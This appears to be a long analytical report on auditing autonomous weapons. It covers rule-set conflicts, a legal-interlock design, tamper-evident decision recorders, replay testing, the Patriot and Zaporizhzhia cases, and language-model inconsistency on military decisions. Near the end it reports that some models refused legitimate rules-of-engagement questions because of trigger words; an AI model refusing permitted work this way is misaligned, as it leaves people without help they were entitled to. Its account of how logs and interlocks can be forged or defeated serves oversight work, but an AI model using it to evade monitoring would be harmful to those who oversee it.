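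| Attack confirmed, no protected site | 81 | Shoot | Shoot |
| Attack not confirmed, other four conditions met, protected site | 2 | Hold | Hold |
| Attack not confirmed, other four conditions met, site unknown | 2 | Shoot | Hold |
| Attack not confirmed, other four conditions met, no protected site | 2 | Shoot | Shoot |
| Attack not confirmed, at least one of the other four not met | 480 | Hold | Hold |

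The revised version passes all 2,916 comparisons, but it is not obviously better. A unit under fire from beside a hospital may have no time to ask anyone, and holding fire could violate its obligation to defend itself. A hospital can also lose its protection under the law of armed conflict if fighters use it to attack, though usually only after a warning. A commander might reasonably keep the first draft's decision in some of those 81 cases, but should do so knowingly.

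Arkin's governor avoids the cancelled protection because it checks prohibitions before anything else, but this also protects an attacker at a protected site. The governor could still fail the test on weaker evidence. Its rule on cultural property applies when the evidence includes a statement that the target is near a landmark. If the software treats a missing statement as false, as many logic programs do, the rule will not veto an attack near a cemetery that is missing from the map.

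Numerical estimates carry the same danger. A blocked camera detects no civilians, so an estimate based only on detected civilians falls when the evidence gets worse. The software must distinguish "searched and found nobody" from "could not see".

Real rule sets are larger. Twenty conditions give about 3.5 billion cases, which a computer can still work through, but 40 give about 12 quintillion, which is too many to check one by one. Engineers can instead use a solver, a program that searches mathematically for a case that breaks a stated requirement and doesn't need to list every case. Someone still has to state the requirement, so a solver will miss the cancelled hospital rule unless the auditor asks whether the software ever shoots at a protected site.

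### A proposal to run rules of engagement as legal clauses

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would give each translated rule a formal legal status. It is a general scheme for governing AI agents, mostly in business and government, but one part covers defence. An armed force would first register each autonomous system in the name of an identified legal person. A legal officer would then review the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as "smart legal instruments", which combine ordinary sentences with clauses that software can run.

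A component called the legal interlock would check each proposed action before the system carried it out. It could allow the action, deny it, refer it to a named person, or forward it to a central system that held information the interlock lacked. For chosen types of engagement, a commander and a legal officer could each be required to obtain a separate "allow". A drone that lost contact with its base would have authority only within limits on area, time and target type that people had set before launch.

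The most original part is how Blycha and colleagues treat vague rules. They would leave a word such as "reasonable" in the sentence and attach a precise clause that need not mean the same thing. In their example, the sentence requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", and the clause requires it to call home five times a day for instructions on buying movie tickets. An agent that makes the calls and buys only what it is told to gets an "allow", and a person or court can decide later whether it was a good agent.

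This avoids pretending that code can define "reasonable", but a weapon could satisfy every clause and still violate the sentence beside it, so a perfect score on the clauses wouldn't show that the weapon had followed the sentence. The proposal also allows a person, an AI model or both to check the action against the sentence beforehand, with doubtful cases going to a responsible person. If a language model does this check, the auditor also has to test whether it gives the same answer when given the same case twice.

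The precise clauses help because the same clause and the same input must always give the same result. Requiring a record of the clause version, the result and the approving officer would also make errors easier to trace. But review by a legal officer does not replace the search for conflicts and gaps, because a lawyer could approve each of the four lines in the first draft above. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents, that interactions between several instruments affect the outcome, and that clauses do not constrain anything they omit.

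The proposal still lacks much of what a weapons auditor needs. It leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The commander and the legal officer still judge who is a lawful target and whether an attack is proportionate, and a new weapon would still need the legal review that international law requires. The architecture also lacks a formal specification of how the interlock reaches its results and a full account of how an attacker might defeat it. Its worked military example involves no decision to fire. It describes a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, with four clauses on board and two at its base.

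There are no test results yet, so the architecture is for now a detailed design for assigning and recording authority, with no evidence that it reduces wrongful shots. Blycha and colleagues report that simulations under way at a supercomputing facility compare the harm AI agents cause under the architecture with the harm they cause under existing controls. They have left the results, and measurements of how much delay the interlock adds, to a technical paper. Even a good result would be weak evidence about rules of engagement unless the simulations included encounters in which the agent had to choose between shooting and holding fire. Two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed provisional patent applications covering the architecture, which is another reason to wait for independent tests.

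### Correct rules and wrong inputs

Checking the rules does not show whether the sensors' answers are true. If each of the six answers in the example is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right in only about 89 per cent of encounters. In the rest, the software applies its rules correctly to a false description of the scene, although not every false answer changes the decision.

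The caution built into "unknown" helps only when the system gives that answer. At Minab, the targeting database still listed the school as part of a military compound, so the system would have answered the protected-site question with a confident "no". On the Vincennes, the crew's reports of a descending F-14 would probably have led to a confident "yes" on hostile intent. The revised rules would have passed every check described here and could still have allowed both attacks.

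An auditor therefore has to test the inputs separately, on scenes where the correct answers are known. For the protected-site question, that means measuring how often the system returns "no" at real hospitals and schools, including ones that opened after the map was last updated, and checking whether it returns "unknown" when smoke or jamming hides them.

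## Recording each decision, including decisions not to fire

Tests on known scenes can measure how often a system misreads a hospital, but they cannot establish what it did in a particular encounter in the field. That requires a decision record, which stores the inputs, rule version, result and human actions for one encounter. Without one, investigators have to work backwards from the damage, as they did in Ukraine in July 2026.

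### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July a small Russian drone, a Molniya, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported in the New York Times (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

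Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that attacked that day sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones. The minicomputer from the strike was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code specifying which kinds of object the drone would attack. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the published article does not show the one that killed the three people. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

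The case that this drone was autonomous is fairly strong because it had target-recognition code. A missing antenna alone would not prove much, since pilots also steer drones through fibre-optic cables and older models fly to coordinates. The code shows what the drone could attack, but not which object the software selected, how certain the identification was, or whether it had selected anything before the crash. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths may therefore have resulted from a navigation error during an attack that people had aimed at a civilian site.

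An earlier Ukrainian case left even less to examine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, made public in June 2026, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The journal still treated the claim as unconfirmed in August. An auditor could not calculate an error rate from either case, because nobody outside the two forces knows what else the drones detected but did not attack.

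### What each record should contain

| Field | What to store | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter number | Weapon, mission and a number that rises by one each time | To notice missing encounters |
| Raw sensor data | Video, radar returns and received signals, including any gaps | To check how the system interpreted the scene |
| Estimates | Each identification and its uncertainty, with "unknown" separate from "no" | To separate sensing errors from rule errors |
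| Versions | Rule set, learned models, settings, maps and target database | To know exactly which system decided |
| Clauses | The value of every condition, the clauses that applied and the result | To trace the decision through the rules |
| Clock time | The time of each step and the clock's likely error | To put events in order |
| Operator's display | The screen and alerts as the operator received them | To judge people on what they could see |
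| Time to act | The interval between the alert and the last chance to stop the shot | To find out whether anyone could have intervened |
| Human actions | Approvals, overrides and changes of settings, with names | To separate human errors from machine errors |
| Outcome | Shot, hold or referral, and later findings about the target | To find errors and their consequences |

The system must store both the raw data and its own estimates. An auditor needs the estimates to see how the software interpreted the data and whether it applied its rules to that interpretation, and needs the raw data to check whether the interpretation was accurate. The Vincennes inquiry, for example, had the radar data but no record of the displays.

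Version numbers are harder to maintain for software that keeps learning. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes models that learn once from fixed data from those that keep updating after deployment. A factory version number identifies the first kind, but is out of date as soon as the second kind updates. For the second kind, the recorder should save a copy of the model after every update, or at least note which update was running. Maps and databases need dates too, since an old entry can matter more than any line of code, as it did at Minab.

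A log that stores only the deciding clause would hide some faults. If a broken map link led the four-line draft rule set to allow a shot near a hospital, an entry with only "line 3, shoot" would look normal. To find the fault, the auditor has to see that the check for a protected site returned "unknown".

The operator's time to act needs a strict definition. Suppose the system detects a target at 12:00:00, alerts the operator three seconds later and launches at 12:00:11. If nobody can recall the missile after launch, the operator had eight seconds to act rather than the eleven since detection, and less if a second alert covered part of the screen. An operator who approves everything within one second of the alert may formally be in the loop without having looked at the picture.

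Findings about the outcome usually arrive days later. Staff should add them as a new entry and leave the earlier fields unchanged, so that whoever sets the reference answer can see what information the system and its operator had at the time without first learning who died.

### Counting holds

Many recorders start saving data when a weapon fires, which seems sensible because shots do the harm. But a file of shots alone cannot support a comparison between machines and people. Suppose that a machine and a group of soldiers each fire 20 times, and that two of the 20 shots are wrongful:

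| | Machine | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 20 | 20 |
| Wrongful shots | 2 | 2 |
| Encounters in which the rules forbade firing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Encounters in which the rules required firing | 20 | 36 |
| Wrongful-shot rate | 0.2% | 2% |
| Wrongful-hold rate | 10% | 50% |

A file of shots would contain only the first two rows, which are the same for the machine and the soldiers. The machine is far better on both rates, but if the two columns were swapped, the soldiers would be far better and the file would not change. However carefully the auditor examined the 40 shots, they could not tell whether the machine or the soldiers did better.

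To count holds, the force has to decide in advance what starts an encounter. A physical limit is safer than the machine's own assessment of the threat, which must not determine the start. If the recorder begins only when the software rates a car as more than 50 per cent likely to be hostile, it will miss every attacker the software never rated that high, and those are the wrongful holds. At a checkpoint, an encounter might instead begin when any vehicle comes within 200 metres and end when it leaves, when someone fires, or after ten minutes. Each encounter then gets a number and a result, even if the result is a hold that nobody thought about.

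The rule must also prevent auditors from counting the same decision to hold fire many times. Software that reassesses a car ten times a second makes 300 assessments as the car approaches for 30 seconds. If it holds fire 299 times and then wrongly shoots, its error rate is 0.3 per cent per assessment but 100 per cent per encounter. The auditor can count a convoy of ten trucks as one encounter or ten, as long as the same rule applies to the soldiers.

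Even a physical limit fails if the sensor never detects the car. An independent camera can provide a second count. If it shows 412 cars and the system has only 409 records, three encounters are missing. Saving random stretches of raw data, including some in which the system reported nothing, is cheaper and will catch some of the same failures.

### Making changes visible

A complete record is of little use if the unit under investigation can edit it without being detected. Engineers can make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same code.

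In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If someone edits record 500 in a log of 1,000, the record's new hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. If someone deletes record 500, record 501 contains the hash of a record that is no longer there. To hide either change, a forger has to rewrite record 501, which changes its hash, and then every record after it.

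A computer can do that in a moment, so a forger who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain. Deleting records from the end is even easier, because removing records 981 to 1,000 leaves 980 that still match each other. Lodging a recent hash with someone outside the unit solves both problems. If an outsider holds the hash of record 1,000, the unit can't alter or remove any of the first 1,000 records without detection.

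Records made after the last hash is lodged remain open to undetected tampering. If the last hash the outsider holds is that of record 960, nobody will notice the deletion of records 981 to 1,000. A force could lodge a hash every ten minutes and again after every shot. A missed lodging would then be a warning sign, although in war the cause will often be jamming rather than tampering.

The chain protects only what the recorder wrote. It would have preserved the staged photographs in the Brereton cases along with genuine ones, and it cannot reveal an encounter that the recorder never logged. A separate sensor can reveal a missing shot by detecting the launch or gunfire. Decisions not to fire produce no such signal, so finding missing ones depends on the independent count.

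### Three proposals for a recorder

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed a recorder to help enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that favours such a ban. Compliance is hard to verify because the same drone can attack under human control or on its own, depending on its software. Inspectors would be unlikely to get access to that software, and an army could replace it the day after an inspection.

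Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether a given instruction will ever run. Nobody can therefore build a scanner that detects hidden autonomous modes in all possible programs, but an auditor can still check a small rule set, such as the one with 729 cases.

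Gubrud and Altmann would therefore check each attack afterwards. The operator's console would save what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", named for its public design, would store only the record's hash and the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon would detect the shot and log its time. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes and could later ask for the full record of a suspicious attack.

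A human command can only have caused a shot if it came first, so the clocks that time the two events must agree closely enough to show their order. If the console's clock is one second ahead of the weapon's and the weapon fires half a second after the command, the records will show the weapon firing first.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) would have inspectors choose attacks at random or when something looks wrong, such as a reaction too fast for a person or more separate swarms than the available operators could control. They would ask for the data months later, when it could no longer affect the fighting. The scheme seems well suited to establishing that a person ordered the shot, but an audit of rules of engagement has to cover more, because a person can order a wrongful shot. The scheme also seals the data for each attack separately and keeps no record of decisions not to fire.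 An auditor could keep the glass boxes and extend them to every encounter.

The ethical black box comes from civilian robotics. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that every robot should carry one, as the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should save the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, the kind of checker Arkin's team built, but does not settle what else to save or how often. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard, in which data flows only from the robot to the recorder so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

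Several choices in the draft would be wrong for a weapon:

- The robot's decision and the reason for it are optional fields.
- By default the recorder saves movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image perhaps every ten. The police officers in the Dutch experiment fired in about half a second, so a whole decision could fall between two entries.
- Each record has a checksum that detects accidental damage. It is deliberately non-cryptographic, so a forger could edit the record and compute a new one.
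- When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

Recorders of this kind normally overwrite old data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. After a shot, investigators would secure the recorder and save the last few hours, but the recorders of units that held fire would continue to overwrite their data. The force would again be left with records only of shots, even though its equipment had recorded every decision not to fire.

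The third proposal comes from the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the association's transparency standard, IEEE 7001. The draft sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users and accident investigators. For investigators of robot accidents, level 1 requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and level 2 requires a time-stamped log of its inputs, commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's main decisions in a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for them, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log. An audit of rules of engagement would need at least level 3, plus a count of decisions not to fire.

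Under the draft, however, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group. For users, level 1 is a manual, so an armed drone with a good manual and no recorder could comply. A buyer should therefore ask what level the system reaches for each group. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would mislead.

None of these publications reports a recorder of this kind on a weapon in service. Altmann wrote in 2024 that his scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. The ethical black box has been tested in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and the robot's log. The worked examples for the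 IEEE draft are a fictional toy bear and a fictional vacuum cleaner. According to Altmann, armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so much of the hardware exists. He and an auditor would have to add the seals, the holds and the outside party.

### Weapons that do not come back

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data just before the attack to the control station, where a computer would hash and store it. This suits a remote-controlled drone, which needs a radio link anyway. It would not have worked for the drones in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas, and a force that wants its drones to avoid emitting radio signals will not want to add a transmitter.

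If the force relies on the recorders it gets back, the sample will be badly skewed, because it will include drones that held fire and flew home but not those that attacked. The Ukrainian investigators had a similar problem, since the intact drones they examined were the ones that had failed to explode. For one-way weapons that transmit nothing, the force can at least seal the mission orders, rule set, model, maps and approvals before launch. Those records would show what the weapon was permitted to attack, but not what it encountered when it arrived.

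Where a data link exists, it may be slow. Ten seconds of video at 5 megabits per second would take nearly an hour and a half to send over a jammed link that carries 10 kilobits per second. A 500-byte summary with the conditions, clauses, versions and times would take less than half a second. The weapon should send the summary first, then the hash of the full record, and then as many still images as it can. If the drone is lost, the hash alone is not enough, because nobody can reconstruct the video from it.

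Encrypting a drone's data protects it from an enemy who captures the drone, but also keeps it from outside investigators. The unencrypted drone computers in Zaporizhzhia helped investigators and also the city's defenders, who have since propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, as Tom's Hardware reports. Any army that learns from this will encrypt its drones. Records are fairly easy to protect, because a weapon can encrypt them with a public key while the private key needed to decrypt them stays at home. The maps and the recognition model are harder to protect, because the drone has to read them in flight. With encrypted drones, outside investigators would depend on the owner for evidence that they could previously take from the wreckage.

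Even hashed records can reveal secrets. Gubrud and Altmann are nearly right that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's files would get "only strings of gibberish", but the files would also contain the time of every attack, and the number of entries would indicate how busy a unit had been. A thief could also work out a very short record by hashing every plausible version of it until one matched. Adding a random number to each record before hashing prevents such guessing, and submitting one hash at fixed times, whether or not anything has happened, hides much of the activity.

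If one unit can decrypt the records, sign new ones and replace the lodged hashes, it can falsify the records without being detected. A reasonable division of control would leave the encrypted records with the armed force, give the decryption key to an inspector outside the chain of command, and lodge the hashes with a third body such as a court or a parliamentary auditor. Each weapon would need its own signing key, so that an enemy who captured one weapon could not forge records for the whole fleet. These measures cannot force a government to open its files, but they can make a refusal or a missing record obvious.

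### Records and explanations

Even a perfect decision record shows only what the system computed. For fixed rules, that almost explains the decision, because the auditor can follow each condition through to the result. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* claims that the logged states of an ethical governor would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly. This is plausible for the governor's own logic, but much less plausible for the image recognition that supplies the governor's facts.

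The record for a learned model might show that version 4.2 received a certain image and gave a 91 per cent probability that the man was holding a rifle. It would not show whether the model responded to the object, his posture or the wall behind him. Separate software can suggest a reason, but that is also an estimate and may be wrong. Those who drafted the IEEE standard disagreed about whether investigators needed an interpretation or only a plain log, since an interpretation can introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made people too confident in a model.

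Auditors should be especially suspicious of a language model's written justification because, like a soldier's mission report, it can repeat the wording of the rules without describing what led to the shot. The recorder should keep any explanation in its own field, with the time and the name of the method that produced it, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the decision. An auditor can then test the explanation by changing the detail it cites and rerunning the encounter. If the explanation cites a rifle, and the model gives the same 91 per cent after the auditor removes the rifle from the image, the explanation is wrong.

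## Replaying decisions and testing the machine under combat conditions

Replaying a recorded encounter on a laboratory copy of a machine can help an auditor find out why the machine fired and whether a corrected version would have held fire. This works only if the copy behaves as the machine did in the field, so the auditor has to confirm that before changing anything.

### The replay procedure

The auditor first restores the exact software version that made the decision, including its learned models, settings, maps and target database, and if possible runs it on the same type of processor. The auditor then feeds in the recorded inputs with their original timing. If a radar report reached the weapon 200 milliseconds late, it must arrive 200 milliseconds late in the replay. Software that tracks a car for half a minute keeps its earlier estimates in memory, so the replay has to start before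 the car appeared or from a saved copy of that memory.

A replay should reproduce the recorded decision and every estimate and rule clause that led to it, because it can reach the same decision to hold fire for a different reason. If anything differs, either the record is incomplete or the system isn't repeatable. The auditor has to find out which, because otherwise any later experiment would mix the effect of a deliberate change with this unexplained difference.

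Once the replay reproduces the original decision, the auditor changes one thing at a time. Suppose the machine shot at a car near a checkpoint. The auditor might rerun the decision with the correct speed, then with a missing clinic added to the map, then with a newer rule set, undoing each change before making the next. If only the corrected speed makes the machine hold fire, the speed error was decisive in this encounter.

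Correcting one fault at a time misses the causes when two or more faults would each have led to the shot alone. If the wrong speed and the missing clinic were such faults, correcting only one would not have prevented the shot, so both would look harmless. The auditor therefore has to test combinations as well. Eight suspected causes give 28 pairs and 256 combinations in all, which most software could run overnight.

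### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

Timing is the simplest reason a replay can produce a different decision from the same data. A weapon may check for a friendly identification signal at a fixed moment, while the signal arrives through a separate channel. If the signal arrives a few milliseconds before the check in the field but a few milliseconds after it in the replay, the weapon can hold fire the first time and shoot the second.

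The order of arithmetic can also matter, because computers round their results. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network adds up a huge number of products, and the last digits of the sum can depend on the order.

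In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued, in a paper that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes at length, that language models' answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, so the same question can get different answers at busy and quiet times. The usual explanation had been that parallel processors finish their sums in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that this is seldom the main reason.

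Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All 1,000 matched once the arithmetic no longer depended on batch size, though full repeatability added about 34 per cent overhead. Course slides from UNC Charlotte also conclude that a model can be fully deterministic if its computation does not vary with the batch.

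A drone's computer may process several objects from one image as a batch, even though it doesn't share a server with other users. The number of cars in view could then slightly change the score of each one. This would matter only near a threshold, for example if a score moved from 0.90001 to 0.89999 when the limit is 0.9. A small difference can grow in a language model, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

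Many language models also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. An engineer can turn this randomness off, or store the random numbers so that a replay uses them again. Repeatability is therefore largely something a buyer can specify and pay for. A third more computing may be acceptable in a planning tool but take too long in a missile defence system that has seconds to act.

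### Where a replay stops being valid

A replay is valid until the machine does something different from what it did in the recording. After that, the recorded inputs no longer match the situation its new action would have created.

Suppose a 30-second recording includes a shot at second 22, and a new version of the software would have flashed a warning light at second 12. The driver in the recording never saw a warning, so the auditor cannot tell from what he did after second 12 how he would have responded to one. If the new version had classified the car differently at second 12 but taken no action, the replay would still be valid, because the driver could not have noticed.

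If the new version behaves identically until second 22 and then holds fire, the auditor knows that it would not have taken that shot at that moment. The replay cannot show whether the car would have stopped or exploded, or whether the machine would have fired two seconds later. To estimate either, the auditor needs a simulation with a model of how drivers react, and the results are only as good as that model. The auditor should run the simulation with several plausible drivers and report which results come from replay and which from simulation.

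### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has taken this method furthest in civilian life. In 2021 its researchers published a study of 72 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 around Chandler, Arizona, where its cars operated. They reconstructed each crash in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, no crash occurred. In the 39 where it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82 per cent of the crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. The rest were unchanged, mostly because another vehicle struck the simulated car from behind.

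The people in these files had all failed to avoid a fatal crash, some of them because they were drunk or distracted, so almost any competent driver would do better. Waymo therefore built a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, and in 2022 it compared the model with its software on a smaller set of the same crashes. The software avoided 75 per cent of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent and 84 per cent for the model. An attentive person would therefore have achieved most of the software's improvement over the drivers in the files, and the same may be true of a rested soldier in Arkin's comparison.

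Waymo's staff ran these studies with the company's own software and simulator, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them. The choice of crashes also favours the machine, because every case is one that people got wrong. A set of crashes caused by Waymo's cars would favour people just as strongly. A fair military test needs ordinary encounters, human errors and machine errors, in known proportions. It also has to account for an enemy trying to make the software fail, which no driver in Chandler was doing.

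### What counts as stress for a machine

For a machine, stress means any combat condition that can raise its error rate, and a tester can apply at least five kinds:

| Stress | How to apply it | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensors | Smoke, snow, a dirty lens, a dead camera | A "no" where the answer should be "unknown" |
| Jamming | Blocked or false navigation, radio and identification signals | Old data that the system treats as current |
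| Overload | Many more objects than usual, all at once | Late or missing checks |
| Deception | Decoys, camouflage, false reports | A confident but wrong identification |
| Unfamiliar scenes | Vehicles, clothing or terrain absent from the training data | High certainty about something new |

A system that keeps learning in the field needs a longer test because, as Homeland Security Newswire notes, an enemy can use deception and electronic warfare to create weaknesses in how such a system adapts. The tester should expose the system to decoys, then remove them and check whether it still makes the errors it learned from them.

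Testers should apply each kind of stress at several strengths and report the error rate at each. If the error rate is 1 per cent in clear air, 2 per cent in light smoke and 30 per cent in heavy smoke, a commander who sees only the average of 11 per cent won't know to keep the machine out of heavy smoke.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked much lower down, where the sky was more cluttered and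 mistakes were more likely. Under early guidance, crews were not supposed to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

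Two safeguards could have corrected the classification, but both failed. The Tornado's encrypted identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery also could not check for the simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the necessary codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic.

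The crew followed its rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement", and listed those rules among the contributory factors. US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), also found that the crew had acted within the rules and without negligence. An auditor would score the shot as correct given the crew's orders and the symbol on its screen, and as wrongful only if the crew, software and sensors were scored together.

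According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army handled human factors in the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different stages, but the difference matters because the British board believed that if the crew had delayed, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. A tester replaying the encounter would need to know which time limit to give a new crew.

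After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had checked the target again. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

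An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had followed their training. Central Command put more weight on individual errors and found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) likewise attributes the shootdown to operators at two batteries.

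Repeatability could not have prevented either shootdown. Given the same descent and missing signals, the software would presumably have labelled the Tornado a missile every time, as would any other battery with the same criteria. Two batteries misidentified the F/A-18, so agreement between them did not protect it.

Ordinary error rates would not have given much warning either. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and wrongly shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. Although that error rate was low, the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 US engagements because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At one error per 20,500 flights, a test with 100 friendly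 flights would almost certainly have produced no wrongful shot.

Operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate, but it never tested that assumption. Its training made this less likely, because crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and operators who have learned to accept the machine's classifications are not an independent check on them. In a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

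The Defense Science Board recommended more human control over the system's main actions, and the Army revised the software. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions behind them were still far too common in a later test of the new version. He also found that the crews were not adequately trained, which made it hard to judge the software fairly.

The board noted that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents, so a full replay may never have been possible. A replay before the war would have been more useful. Testers could have run the classification criteria over radar recordings of ordinary friendly flights, with the identification signals removed, and counted how many aircraft the software labelled as missiles. Repeatability helps here because a machine can classify thousands of recorded flights without fatigue or memory of the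 answers affecting the results.

### Language models on military decisions

Two messages with the same meaning are different inputs to a language model, so a model with repeatable arithmetic can still give inconsistent advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, by Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, separates the two problems. The researchers collected 20 answers at a time to the same crisis briefing and scored the difference between every pair, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and rearranging sentences 0.17, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as differences in meaning. Even at a low temperature of 0.2, the OpenAI models' answers differed more than rewording would explain.

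The researchers then set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the briefing that all meant the same thing. The advice still varied, for most models by about as much as it had at a temperature of 0.2. Two lieutenants who type "car approaching fast" and "vehicle closing at speed" might therefore get different recommendations, even from a machine that always gives the same output for the same input. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the main experiments used a single crisis over Taiwan, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

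Newer studies focus on whether models' answers are correct. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, US rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. Some models refused to answer questions about permission to fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. If a weapon relied on advice from such a model, a refusal could cause it to wrongly hold fire.

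These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would decide whether to fire. One question asks what limits an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option restates the principle of proportionality. A model can choose it without being able to judge whether any particular attack is proportionate. Language models wrote the questions, and the people who checked them kept violent content out. Battle reports would contain plenty of it, so models might refuse more often when given them.

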